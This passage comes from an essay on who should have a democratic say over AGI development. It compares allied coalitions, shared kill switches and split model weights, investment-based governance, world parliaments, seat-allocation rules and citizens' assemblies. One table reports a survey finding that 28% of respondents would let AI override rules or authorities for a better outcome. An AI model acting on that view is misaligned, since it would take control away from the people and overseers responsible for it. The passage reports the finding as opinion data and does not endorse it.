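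The rule that counts founders treats people unequally in a different way. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, with about 93 million people between them, could block a major decision, while Japan, Germany and Britain, with about 276 million, could not. The veto would also not protect a German whose government was outvoted unless three other governments agreed with hers.

Many international bodies have similar faults, and nobody expects them to work like a national election. The more serious problem is that allies can never win an ordinary decision when they disagree with Washington. Miller's defence of majority rule, discussed earlier, was that people who lose one vote can expect to win others. These allies win only when they agree with Washington, and then their votes are not needed.

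MacAskill would answer that the United States is unlikely to accept less than a majority of the votes, and that the realistic alternative is an American project in which allies have no votes. That is a good reason for an ally to join, but it does not show that the ally's citizens have the say they are entitled to.

### Kill switches and a time limit

MacAskill adds physical and technical safeguards to the votes. Half of the project's data centres would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a piece, so that nobody could unlock the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

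These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has succeeded. They matter a great deal for Pettit's idea of domination, because a promise that Washington physically cannot break protects its allies better than one it could break at will. An ally that could use a kill switch on its own would have far more power than its vote gives it. But half of the chips would be on American soil, and they could run a model if given usable weights. Nobody has settled whether the safeguards would hold against a determined American government, which is partly an engineering question.

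The arrangement would also be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. An expert committee could decide when the project had reached AGI. MacAskill wants to avoid making the world's institutions permanent while people understand little about what they need.

Intelsat's history gives some hope that the United States would give up a majority. It began with about 61% of the shares under a temporary agreement, and the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any one member to 40% of the votes. But the United States still needed other countries then, because an American could not telephone Germany by satellite without a German ground station. A country with AGI might need its partners much less. MacAskill's deadline falls after the breakthrough, when the allies would have the least to bargain with and the United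 States could refuse any new treaty that took away its majority. Allies would do better to settle the permanent terms before the breakthrough, even if that meant deciding some things too early.

### Coalitions without a shared vote

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a looser coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called on democracies to build AI according to their common values and gradually draw in the rest of the world. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits, defend one another and refuse to use AI for repression. They would also help one another through any employment crisis.

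An ally might gain more from this long list than from a seat on MacAskill's board. But Amodei describes coordination among sovereign states, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs", and does not propose a vote on which models to train or release. Since the leading companies are American, decisions about their models would presumably remain American affairs. Japan could have belonged to such a coalition in June 2026 and still had no vote on the order that cut off every foreigner from Anthropic's strongest models.

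Statists should find this proposal attractive, because each people keeps control of its own laws. It may also be easier to set up, since Washington would give up very little. A less obvious drawback is that allies would give up much of their bargaining power without getting a vote in exchange. According to MacAskill, their best way to win a share of control is to threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment from the United States or to supply China instead. But Amodei asks them to share that equipment freely within the coalition and keep it from adversaries.

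*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a University of Cambridge paper, proposes something between the two. The United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would jointly fund enormous computing clusters and train frontier models on them, starting with a pilot project. If the pilot succeeded, the remaining private and national projects would join. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security.

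Belfield considers the F-35 fighter aircraft programme the closest model. The United States leads the programme, and its partners fall into three tiers. Countries that contribute more receive more technology, their firms can bid for more contracts, and they get the aircraft sooner.

Belfield considers several ways of voting but expects the United States to reject them all, because it might be outvoted or the project might become deadlocked. More likely, American officials would make the decisions after notifying or consulting the allies. Allies could still negotiate terms before joining, complain afterwards, and withdraw if ignored, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. The project would therefore have to keep most of them reasonably satisfied.

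The allies' threat to leave is strongest at the beginning, when the project needs money and chips, and weaker after they have paid for clusters in another country. Belfield also doubts that the allies could easily start a rival project, because Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence against China. And the leading country can expel a partner. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkey had already paid about $1.4 billion.

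Even so, Belfield ranks an allied project as more legitimate than either a national or a private one, because several democratically accountable governments would form it. But he defines a legitimate process as one that people can and do widely accept as fair, and that spreads the benefits broadly. This combines perceived legitimacy with good results. A project could do well on both without giving allied citizens any input, and he predicts that their governments would have a mostly consultative role. He argues more convincingly that a joint project would bring more public debate, since parliaments in several countries would have to approve the money.

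One of his suggestions might help allies more than a minority vote would. If security were good enough, the project could give a trained model's weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. A Japanese agency with its own working copy would not need American permission for everyday use. The agency would have no say over the next model, but Washington would find it much harder to switch off the current one.

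### Buying a voice

Foreigners can already own part of an American AI company by buying its shares, without needing any government to grant them a vote. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a system based on this, in which one or more AGI companies are open to investors from every country, including rival powers. The host government would regulate the companies for safety and make it as hard as possible for itself to confiscate them. Spreading data centres over several countries could also make confiscation harder.

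The argument rests partly on property rights being firmly established. Courts and investors have long experience of protecting shareholders, while a new international body would have to earn trust during an emergency. Powerful people abroad would also have a personal reason to want the company to succeed, and rival states might feel slightly less pressure to race. Bostrom says existing practice is already an imperfect version of the model. He is not strongly committed to the model and offers it mainly for comparison with other plans.

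Bostrom argues that selling shares in an AGI project may spread ownership more equally than nationalising it. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If the US government owned the project on behalf of all Americans equally, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He roughly estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92.

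So both arrangements are extremely unequal, and they differ mostly in how they treat Americans and well-off people elsewhere. A Kenyan farmer with no savings has no part in either. Bostrom replies that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to buy them, and let those people vote on how to use the shares.

Anthropic's share sale shows what that might cost. The company went public on 19 November 2026 and was worth about $1.75 trillion at that day's closing price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). One per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $17.5 billion, roughly an eighth of everything Kenya produces in a year. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, could pay that with less than 1% of its money.

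Waiting is expensive too. In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised money at a valuation of $183 billion from investors including the Singaporean state fund GIC and a pension fund for Ontario teachers. One per cent of the company cost about $1.8 billion then, so the price rose almost tenfold in under 15 months.

These shares give the public very little control, because the founders keep their 50.1% of the vote however many shares the public buys. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this majority comes from a single special share, which new stock cannot dilute. Anthropic warns in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

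Public shareholders are thus in much the same position as American allies under MacAskill's simple majority. Dividing the whole company equally among the world's 8.2 billion people would give each person about $213 worth, or roughly two shares. About 96% of the shares would then belong to people outside the United States, but those people could still lose every vote as long as the founders kept their special share. However, if most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public vote, and it disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

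Bostrom's ideal company would spread votes more widely than Anthropic does, although he too allows for shares with extra votes. Suppose it gave every share one vote and people bought shares in proportion to their incomes. Americans would then have about 26% of the votes, the same as their share of the world's income and far less than the 52% in MacAskill's plan. Kenyans, who are 0.7% of the world's people, would have about 0.1%. In practice Americans would have many more votes, because foreigners own only about a fifth of the shares in American companies.

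Allocating votes by wealth has some advantages. Investors who could lose their money have a reason to pay attention, and a foreign fund can buy shares this year, while a treaty might take ten years. But the proportional view from earlier in the debate would match votes to everything people have at stake, including their lives and jobs. Poor people may have as much at stake as rich people, and more if AGI replaces their work and they have no savings. Giving each person one vote reflects these differences badly, but allocating votes by wealth often gives less say to the people with more at stake.

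Owning shares can also change what a person wants. A Kenyan nurse who owned shares in Anthropic would gain if it charged hospitals more, even though she would want it to charge less because of her work. A fund that voted on behalf of all Kenyans could weigh both interests, but if it held only a small stake, it could be outvoted by shareholders who mostly wanted profit.

Shares would give foreigners no vote in the US government, which can overrule the company. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order covered every foreign national, including those whose savings were invested in Anthropic.

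## A world parliament and other forms of global democratic control

MacAskill's coalition would give votes to allied governments, but about nine in ten people live outside its nine founding countries. Supporters of global democracy want those people to have a say through institutions accountable to everyone. Goodin's version is extreme, with a worldwide electorate for virtually every decision. Most supporters instead want a global body that decides only global questions and leaves the rest to states.

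### Held and Archibugi on layers of authority

The British political theorist David Held and his Italian colleague Daniele Archibugi developed the best-known version, cosmopolitan democracy, in the 1990s. Held's lecture *Democracy and Globalization* (1997) starts from the growing number of issues that cross borders, such as environmental damage and global communication networks. Voting gives people control over their lives only if the politicians they elect control the decisions that affect them. As more of these decisions move beyond the reach of any one parliament, citizens lose control even though they still vote.

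Held proposed dividing authority into layers, from the city to the world, with each layer answering to the individuals who live under it. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), he suggested assigning an issue to a layer by asking how widely it affects people across territories, how seriously it affects them, and whether a lower layer could handle it adequately. A city can run its own buses, but stabilising the climate is beyond any single city or country. This preference for the lowest layer that can do the job is called subsidiarity, and the European Union uses it too.

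In *Cosmopolitan Democracy* (2011), Archibugi and Held say they avoid the word "global" because they also want changes in local, national and regional politics. In *Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics*, Archibugi sums up the aim as "to globalize democracy while, at the same time, democratizing globalization".

Neither wanted a single world state, but Held's long-term plans included a global parliament, enforceable global law and a gradual transfer of military force to regional and global bodies. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) count him among the scholars who reject the label "world government" but propose something much like one. That description seems fair, at least for the matters that global institutions would control.

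### How a parliament could start

In *Bridging the Globalization Gap* (2001), the American international lawyers Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss proposed an elected global assembly with mainly advisory powers, so that states would not have to give up power at first. About 20 countries could found it by treaty, or civil-society groups could organise elections themselves with help from any willing governments. Campaigners would then press other countries to join. Falk and Strauss expected lobby groups to seek the assembly's support because no other elected body could speak for the world, and they expected formal powers to follow. The assembly might eventually become one chamber of a world legislature, with the UN General Assembly as the other.

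They also hoped that delegates would form coalitions around interests and beliefs instead of nationality. On AI, for example, a Kenyan trade unionist might vote with an American one against a Kenyan software investor.

A separate campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly began in April 2007. Around 150 nongovernmental organisations and more than 500 members of parliament had joined it by the time Carnegie Council published *A United Nations Parliamentary Assembly Could Drive Global Innovation*. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, a former UN secretary-general, endorsed the idea. At first, national parliaments would send some of their own members, and direct elections could come later. The General Assembly could create the assembly as an advisory body under Article 22 of the UN Charter, without a Charter amendment, which the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto.

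Both plans take the European Parliament as their model. It began as an advisory body of appointed members, held its first direct elections in 1979, and had a veto over roughly 80% of European legislation by the early 2000s, according to The Nation's *Toward a Global Parliament*. Its history shows that an assembly can gain power after it starts work. But Europe's governments had already accepted common laws and a common court, and they all had to agree to each new power. The world's governments have no comparable commitment to each other. Turnout in European elections also fell as the Parliament grew stronger, from 62% in 1979 to 43% in 2014, before rising to 51% in 2024.

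Looking back after 22 years, Falk and Strauss (2024) concede that their proposal for a global parliament "never came close to fruition". They still hope that, as American dominance declines, the United States will prefer such a parliament to a world led by China. But AI has so far given American leaders reason to hope they can keep their dominance.

### What a world body could decide about AGI

Held's questions sort the decisions about AGI quite well. Training a system that might cause a worldwide catastrophe affects everyone severely, and only the country that hosts the project can control it. If any decision belongs at the global layer, this one does. Some choices about a model's behaviour belong there too, such as whether it would help one government overthrow another, but Kenya should decide how the model teaches history in Kenyan schools. Access belongs there only in part. A global body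 could require notice before a supplier cuts off a country's hospitals, but it need not decide which clinic uses which model.

Even an advisory assembly could question the heads of AI companies in public, publish what it learned about incidents like the Medicare breach, and vote on whether a planned training run was acceptable. OpenAI or the White House could ignore the vote, though this would do them some political damage. To make binding decisions, an assembly would need control over something that developers need. The Millennium Project's *Phase 2 AGI Governance Research* (2024) asked experts about one possibility, putting the most powerful chips into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision. All countries that joined the treaty would have equal rights of access. A parliament could approve the rules for such centres and dismiss their managers.

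The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, was asking about a UN agency, which governments would run. Most proposals for global control of AI are for agencies of this kind. *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium* (2024), by the campaigner Guerreschi, comes closer to Held's idea. Guerreschi wants a diverse group of states to call a global constituent assembly, which would design a federal organisation to manage AI. The organisation would build its own AI supply chain and stay open to every state on equal terms. He cites Sam Altman's remark in 2023 that the world needed something like the American constitutional convention of 1787, though Altman was describing an ideal and OpenAI has not called a convention.

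### Who would get the seats

Any world assembly has to decide how many votes each country gets. The table divides 1,000 votes among the 193 members of the United Nations, using rounded populations.

| Country | Population | One state, one vote | One person, one vote | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.47 billion | 5 | 179 | 46 |
| China | 1.41 billion | 5 | 172 | 45 |
| United States | 340 million | 5 | 41 | 22 |
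| Nigeria | 240 million | 5 | 29 | 19 |
| Iceland | 400,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

If every state had the same number of votes, as in the UN General Assembly, an Icelander would have about 3,700 times the voting weight of an Indian. The 97 smallest states would have a majority of the votes with about 3.5% of the world's people.

Giving each person an equal vote would remove that unfairness, but India and China together could then block anything that needed a two-thirds majority. Iceland would get no seat unless the assembly had about 20,000 members. The European Parliament compromises by giving small countries more seats than their populations alone would justify. Malta has 6 seats and Germany has 96, although Germany has about 150 times as many people.

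In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule, which gives each country in an assembly votes in proportion to the square root of its population. He assumed that each country's delegates vote together, following the majority at home. A voter's chance of tipping the national result falls only with the square root of the population. India has about 3,700 times as many people as Iceland, so an Indian voter is about 61 times less likely to decide how her country votes. If India gets 61 times as many votes as Iceland, the two voters have roughly equal influence over the assembly.

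Penrose's calculation treats people's votes as independent coin tosses, which real votes are not. It also depends on delegates voting as national blocks. If they voted by party, as Falk and Strauss hope, there would be no reason to use square roots, and equal votes for individuals would be fairer. The square-root rule seems best suited to an assembly of governments.

Americans would have little reason to like any of the three results, which are all far below the 52% in MacAskill's plan. The square-root rule halves the share they would get by population, because most countries are smaller than the United States.

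AGI could also let one country take over an assembly that gave everyone an equal vote. Forethought points out that a country might use AGI to multiply its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens. It proposes fixing each country's share of the votes in advance, though the shares would grow less fair as real populations changed.

### Dahl's doubt

Robert Dahl, who had once suggested that everyone affected by a government should take part in it, did not think this could work at the world level. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He argued that even in well-established democracies, most citizens know little about foreign policy and have little control over it. An international body is even further removed from citizens, and its officials have to bargain among peoples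 with very different interests. Dahl preferred to call such bodies bureaucratic bargaining systems. He thought they might be worth having, but that people should count the loss of democracy as a disadvantage.

His worry has some basis, since a member of a 1,000-seat world parliament would represent 8.2 million people, compared with about 2.7 million for a member of India's lower house and 780,000 for a member of the US House of Representatives. But very large electorates can still restrain a government. About 640 million Indians voted in the 2024 election, and the ruling party unexpectedly lost its majority.

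The loss of influence that Dahl describes would also fall mainly on Americans. If a world parliament took over decisions about training AGI, American voters would lose most of their influence over those decisions, while Kenyan voters, who now have none, would gain a little. Dahl's argument is strongest against moving powers that a national parliament really has, such as Kenya's power to regulate its own clinics.

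### Delegates from dictatorships

The Chinese Communist Party would choose China's 172 delegates, even if the voting rule treated individuals equally. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, estimated in 2025 that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. That figure includes India, which has competitive elections, because V-Dem thinks the government has weakened the press and the opposition too much for the country to count as a democracy. An assembly that gave every person equal weight could therefore give dictators a great deal of power that was meant for their subjects.

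Falk and Strauss would admit to a world parliament only countries that agree to free and fair elections. This would keep out the Chinese Communist Party's delegates, but it would also leave 1.4 billion Chinese people unrepresented because their government doesn't allow such elections. A UN Parliamentary Assembly would take members from existing parliaments, including China's, even though it isn't freely elected. Ordinary people could instead be chosen by lot, though a dictatorship could still pressure them or their families.

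The case for excluding the Chinese delegates is stronger when the assembly has binding power. A Chinese official who speaks in an advisory debate does little harm, and other delegates may learn something about Beijing's fears. Giving Beijing a block of 172 votes on who controls an AGI is much more dangerous. China's 1.4 billion people may still have a claim to a say, but giving their government those votes is a bad way to meet it.

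Falk and Strauss add that a global parliament might protect democracy within countries. A mayor who wants to become a dictator has to contend with the country's democratic government, but a president who wants the same faces no comparable institution above the national level. This is optimistic, since a parliament with only advisory powers could do little more than protest.

### American refusal and slow procedures

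Forethought argues against global democracy on practical grounds. The United States would almost certainly refuse to give up as much power as it would require. Campaigners who insisted on it might also prevent a smaller coalition from forming, and the American government could then build AGI alone.

Ghassim and Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021. They asked some about a world government with no further description, and others about one that would represent people through free and fair elections or other kinds of participation. Counting each country equally, 48% supported the first and 67% the second. Weighted by population, the figures were 58% and 71%. The United States was the only country where no version won a majority, so public opinion gives American politicians little reason to reconsider the idea. The samples were online, the questions did not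 mention AI, and respondents did not have to consider the possible downsides of such a government. The results still count against the common belief that nearly everyone rejects a world government.

A parliament could begin without the Americans, as the International Criminal Court did in 2002. That court has more than 120 members, but the United States has never joined and has imposed sanctions on its officials. A parliament without American members would likewise have no authority over an American laboratory, but its members could agree to buy only models whose training the parliament had approved. In scenario A, where they could buy from somebody else, boycotting unapproved models might hurt American companies enough to change their behaviour. In scenario B, a country that depends on American AI would find a boycott hard to carry out, and in scenario C a boycott would be useless.

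That refusal makes a parliament unlikely, which matters a great deal to anyone choosing what to campaign for. But a claim is not bad just because the powerful will not grant it. Most people who have won the vote had to overcome opposition from those who already had it.

Speed is a more awkward problem because it would remain even if the United States joined. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. A world parliament would probably be slower. It could avoid some of the delay by setting conditions in advance, such as a threshold of computing power above which training needs permission. It would then leave individual decisions to an agency that it could question and dismiss. National parliaments handle new medicines this way. This approach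 would work less well in an intelligence explosion, when the conditions might become obsolete within months.

### The survey behind the case for exclusion

Forethought also argues that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, only 31% thought so.

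The source appears to be a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a copy of the Forethought note with its footnotes, lists 22 countries, all among the 24 that Pew surveyed. However, Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* gives a median of 31% for all 24 countries, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. So the typical country surveyed had the same level of support that Forethought reports for its likely coalition.

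Pew's analysis does not contain the 64% figure. Forethought probably weighted each country by population, which gives a result in the sixties. India has about two fifths of the people in the 24 countries, and without its 85%, a figure of 64% would fall to just under half. Weighting by population is reasonable for judging an assembly in which every person counts equally, but it makes the contrast depend heavily on India. The survey left out China.

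The answers do not show that most of these people want to abolish democracy, because respondents could call several systems good and most approved of representative democracy. When Pew asked people an open question about what would improve democracy in their country, hardly anyone proposed replacing it, and the share reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. In their experiment, Ghassim and Pauli asked directly about a world government, and people liked it much better when it was democratic. Support was generally higher in less free countries.

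No one applies this test to voters at home either. Pew found that 32% of Americans, according to the Sri Lankan magazine Counterpoint, and 49% of right-leaning South Koreans approved of a strong leader or military rule. Nobody at Forethought suggests that these people should lose their votes.

Forethought could answer that it is worried about risk, not about who deserves a vote. MacAskill and Hadshar give a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If doing so requires four leaders to cooperate, the chance of it happening is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But the model assumes that each leader's intentions are independent of the others', and authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another.

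Adding members can raise or lower this risk, depending on the voting rule. Suppose a coalition has five members, each with a 20% chance of a bad leader, and a takeover needs a majority. The chance that most members have bad leaders is about 6%. If four countries join, each with a 60% chance of a bad leader, it rises to about 20%. But if a takeover needs every member's agreement, adding the same four countries cuts the chance that all the leaders are bad from 0.03% to 0.004%. Forethought's worry is therefore a good argument against letting a bare world majority change who controls AGI, but a poor one against giving more countries a veto over such a change.

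Forethought also argues that widening the coalition would add little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. By the same reasoning, taking the vote away from nine in ten Americans would matter little. That might be true if most of the benefit of democracy is a variety of views. But the Americans who lost the vote would still have a complaint, because other people would be ruling them without their consent. The nine tenths of humanity outside the coalition would have the same complaint.

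### What exists at the end of 2026

No global body has authority over the training or release of AI models. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes overlapping arrangements with no central institution. International organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, slightly more than national authorities did.

The United Nations General Assembly created two new bodies in August 2025. The table compares them with an organisation that China proposed in July 2025 and with the two parliamentary plans.

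| Body | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints on the secretary-general's recommendation | Assess existing research and publish an annual report that does not prescribe policies |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil-society groups | Meet once a year to discuss and share experience |
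| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it | Governments that join | Coordinate rules and standards, and help developing countries to use AI |
| UN Parliamentary Assembly (proposed) | Members of national parliaments | Debate and advise, at first |
| Falk and Strauss's parliament (proposed) | Delegates whom citizens elect | Debate and advise, at first |

Neither UN body can inspect a laboratory, demand information, stop a training run or restore a country's access to a model. Their remit also excludes military uses, which could be much of what an AGI project does for the US government. The panel's members serve as individuals, so the Kenyan public has no representative there. In the Dialogue, Kenyans depend on their government to speak for them. The panel could still help Kenyans, because a government without its own AI laboratories needs independent advice on how dangerous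 a new system is.

China's premier, Li Qiang, presented the cooperation organisation in Shanghai in July 2025 as a way to stop AI from becoming "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal did not include elections or any power to block a member's training runs. A year later, Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Who should regulate global AI?* that China was trying to lead the regulation of AI worldwide. A Kenyan minister might get cheaper technology and a more respectful hearing in Shanghai than in Washington. But China's government does not let its own citizens vote it out, and an organisation of governments would give Kenyan citizens no direct say.

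In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States has no veto there, so a similar majority could create an advisory parliamentary assembly over its objections. It could refuse to send members and withhold money, as it has from other UN bodies, but it could not stop other countries' delegates from meeting or inviting the heads of American AI companies to answer questions.

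## Representatives and citizens' assemblies for people without a vote

A Kenyan nurse who lives in London can vote in British general elections, because Britain extends the vote to residents from Commonwealth countries. So a state can give people a say without making them citizens. But most of the people an American AGI would affect live outside the United States, and Congress is very unlikely to let them vote from abroad. They could still be represented by somebody they did not elect, or by a few of them drawn by lot.

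### Burke and the American colonists

In 1765 the British Parliament imposed a stamp tax on its American colonies, which elected none of its members. Thomas Whately, the Treasury official who drafted the tax, argued that Parliament represented the colonists "virtually". He wrote that nine tenths of the people in Britain had no vote either, and that every member of Parliament was supposed to serve the whole nation, not just his own voters.

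The Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany replied the same year that people in Britain without a vote paid the same taxes as neighbours who had one, so a member of Parliament who protected voters protected the others too. A tax on Americans, he argued, cost British voters nothing and might spare them a tax. Parliament repealed the stamp tax in 1766, largely because British merchants were losing American customers.

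In 1775 Edmund Burke ridiculed the idea that virtual representation could extend to the American colonies, but he did not reject it in every case. In a 1792 letter about Irish Catholics, who could not vote for Parliament, he described it as "a communion of interests" and feelings between a people and those who act in its name without being chosen by it. He thought this could work better than an election, since voters sometimes choose badly. But he also thought it could not last unless the people represented had some real votes, and he wanted Catholics to get them.

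Americans already represent Kenyans in this sense on some questions. A senator who demands careful testing of AGI to protect Ohio from a catastrophe also protects Nairobi. In June 2026 foreign customers benefited because American customers wanted Anthropic's models back, much as the colonists had benefited because the merchants wanted repeal. But Dulany's reply applies to the question of how much of the profit to send abroad, because American voters would lose nothing by neglecting Kenyans and might gain.

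### Speaking for people who did not choose you

The British political theorist Michael Saward thinks elections are only one way to become a representative. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), he describes representation as a claim to stand for a group, made to an audience that may accept or reject it. One of his examples is the Irish singer Bono, who said he represented Africans who had no voice. Bono admitted that they hadn't asked him to and hoped they were glad he did. Saward thinks the legitimacy of such a claim, even without an election, depends on whether the people concerned accept it in conditions where they can judge it freely.

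An AGI project could have an official advocate for foreigners, who would read internal documents, speak at board meetings and publish objections. The United States would give up little, and the advocate could at least raise the interests of foreign hospitals before officials cut off their access to the AGI. But if Washington appointed the advocate, people abroad would have no way to accept or reject her. To meet Saward's test, she might need to be confirmed every two years by foreign parliaments, trade unions or medical associations, which could also dismiss her.

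An advocate can complain but cannot punish anyone, a problem the American political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein addresses in *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007). Holding the powerful to account normally requires a standard of conduct, information about whether they met it, and a sanction if they did not. Poor people often cannot impose the sanction. Rubenstein uses the term "surrogate accountability" for cases where a third party imposes it for them, as when shoppers in rich countries boycott a brand over conditions in its foreign factories.

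Australia could become a surrogate of this kind. Its planned standards could require frontier AI companies to report serious incidents in every country, including those too small to set their own conditions. A company that hid a breach in Kenya would then risk losing its Australian customers. Rubenstein considers surrogates second best, because they may misunderstand the people they act for or have other aims, and those people usually cannot punish a bad surrogate. Australians might also lose interest in Kenya once their own portals were secure.

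In *Fuzzy Citizenship in Global Society* (2012), Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, argues that people can belong to a demos to different degrees. He would give foreigners votes in a state whose decisions affect them, but less electoral influence than its citizens have.

On this model, an oversight board for a US-controlled AGI might have 15 members, 5 of them non-Americans. The five could never win a vote alone, but if they voted together, they would decide every question on which the ten Americans split 7 to 3 or more closely. They would have much more influence than the allies would have on ordinary decisions in MacAskill's coalition, where the United States casts its 52% of the vote as a single block. This advantage depends on the American members voting as individuals. If a president could appoint all ten and dismiss anyone who disobeyed,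 the foreign members would have very little influence.

Somebody would still have to choose the five representatives, and a lottery avoids the problems with both appointment and election. If foreign governments appointed them, many people would get a representative picked by a dictator, and a worldwide election would raise most of the difficulties of a world parliament.

### How organisers draw a global assembly

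A mini-public is a small group, drawn by lot to mirror a population, that hears evidence, deliberates and gives a judgement. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis was an early attempt to hold one for the whole world. A computer picked 100 points on a map, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near each point then found several people willing to take part. A second lottery chose 100 members from these people so that the group roughly matched the world's population in sex, age, education and views on climate change.

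The members met online for 68 hours between October and December. Local hosts helped with internet connections and interpretation, so people without a computer or any English could take part. The members heard experts, talked in small groups and wrote a declaration, which they presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The negotiators had no duty to answer it, and it had little visible effect on the talks.

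*Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) describes a successor that used much the same method. Its 105 members discussed the world's food system in 14 three-hour online sessions between January and March 2026. The organisers adjusted the draw to give regions threatened by climate change slightly more members than their share of the population. An assembly on AGI could make a similar adjustment for countries that depend heavily on American models, which would bring each country's influence closer to proportion with what it has at stake.

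The next table shows how many seats some countries could expect if everyone in the world had the same chance of selection. The last column shows the chance that a simple lottery for 100 seats would select no one from a country.

| Country | Share of the world's people | Expected seats out of 100 | Expected seats out of 1,000 | Chance of no seat out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.9% | 18 | 179 | Almost none |
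| China | 17.2% | 17 | 172 | Almost none |
| United States | 4.1% | 4 | 41 | 1% |
| Indonesia | 3.5% | 3 | 35 | 3% |
| Pakistan | 3.1% | 3 | 31 | 4% |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 3 | 29 | 5% |
| Brazil | 2.6% | 3 | 26 | 7% |
| Kenya | 0.7% | 0 or 1 | 7 | 50% |

In the smaller assembly of 100 seats, chance would usually give the United States anywhere from 1 to 8. Organisers can prevent this by fixing the number of seats for each country or region in advance. They also have to decide whether to include children. About half of Nigerians are under 18, so if only adults could serve, Nigeria would get roughly 21 seats out of 1,000 instead of 29. An adults-only assembly would also leave out the people who will live with AGI the longest.

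The opinions in a random group also vary by chance. If the world were evenly divided on a question, the result in a group of 100 would usually fall within about 10 percentage points of the true split, and in a group of 1,000 within about 3. If 55% of the world's people opposed a training run, a random group of 100 would still have a majority in favour about 13% of the time, before any discussion. With 1,000 members, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. So 100 people may be enough to write thoughtful recommendations, but they are too few to settle a close vote about a risk to everyone.

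Even the larger group would be too small to show what people in each country think. Its 41 Americans would give a very rough picture of American opinion, and its 7 Kenyans would give almost no indication of Kenyan opinion. A larger sample would also still miss people who refuse to take part or whom local organisations never reach. Recruiting in China would be especially difficult because it would almost certainly require the government's tolerance. A secret ballot would protect Chinese members when they voted, but they would still be exposed when they spoke in discussions.

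### What companies have asked the public about AI

The exercises on AI have had more participants than the climate assembly but a much narrower reach. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises a forum that Meta, Microsoft and four other companies backed in November 2025. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs a series called Global Dialogues and reviewed its first full year in *Democracy and AI*. In the best-known older exercise, from 2023, Huang, Liao and colleagues trained an Anthropic model on principles that the public had helped to write (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

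| Exercise | People | Question | A main finding | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | How should people use AI agents? | Caution about medical and financial tasks, less so if users approve the final step | Meta names none |
| OpenAI's survey, August 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Which of four answers to a prompt is best? | About 80% agreement with the Model Spec | OpenAI adopted some changes and deferred or rejected others |
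| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 10,000 in more than 70 countries, in six rounds | What do people want and fear from AI? | 28% would let AI override rules or authorities for a better outcome | The organisers report that companies and governments used the results in testing models and in purchasing plans |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | What principles should a chatbot follow? | Broad agreement, with more stress on objectivity | Anthropic added one principle, on disability, to Claude's constitution in 2024 |

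The agents forum came closest to a mini-public. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* explains that academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance, and that participants questioned experts and talked in small groups. The samples were representative of both countries, but those countries together have only 22% of the world's people, and the companies behind the forum did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

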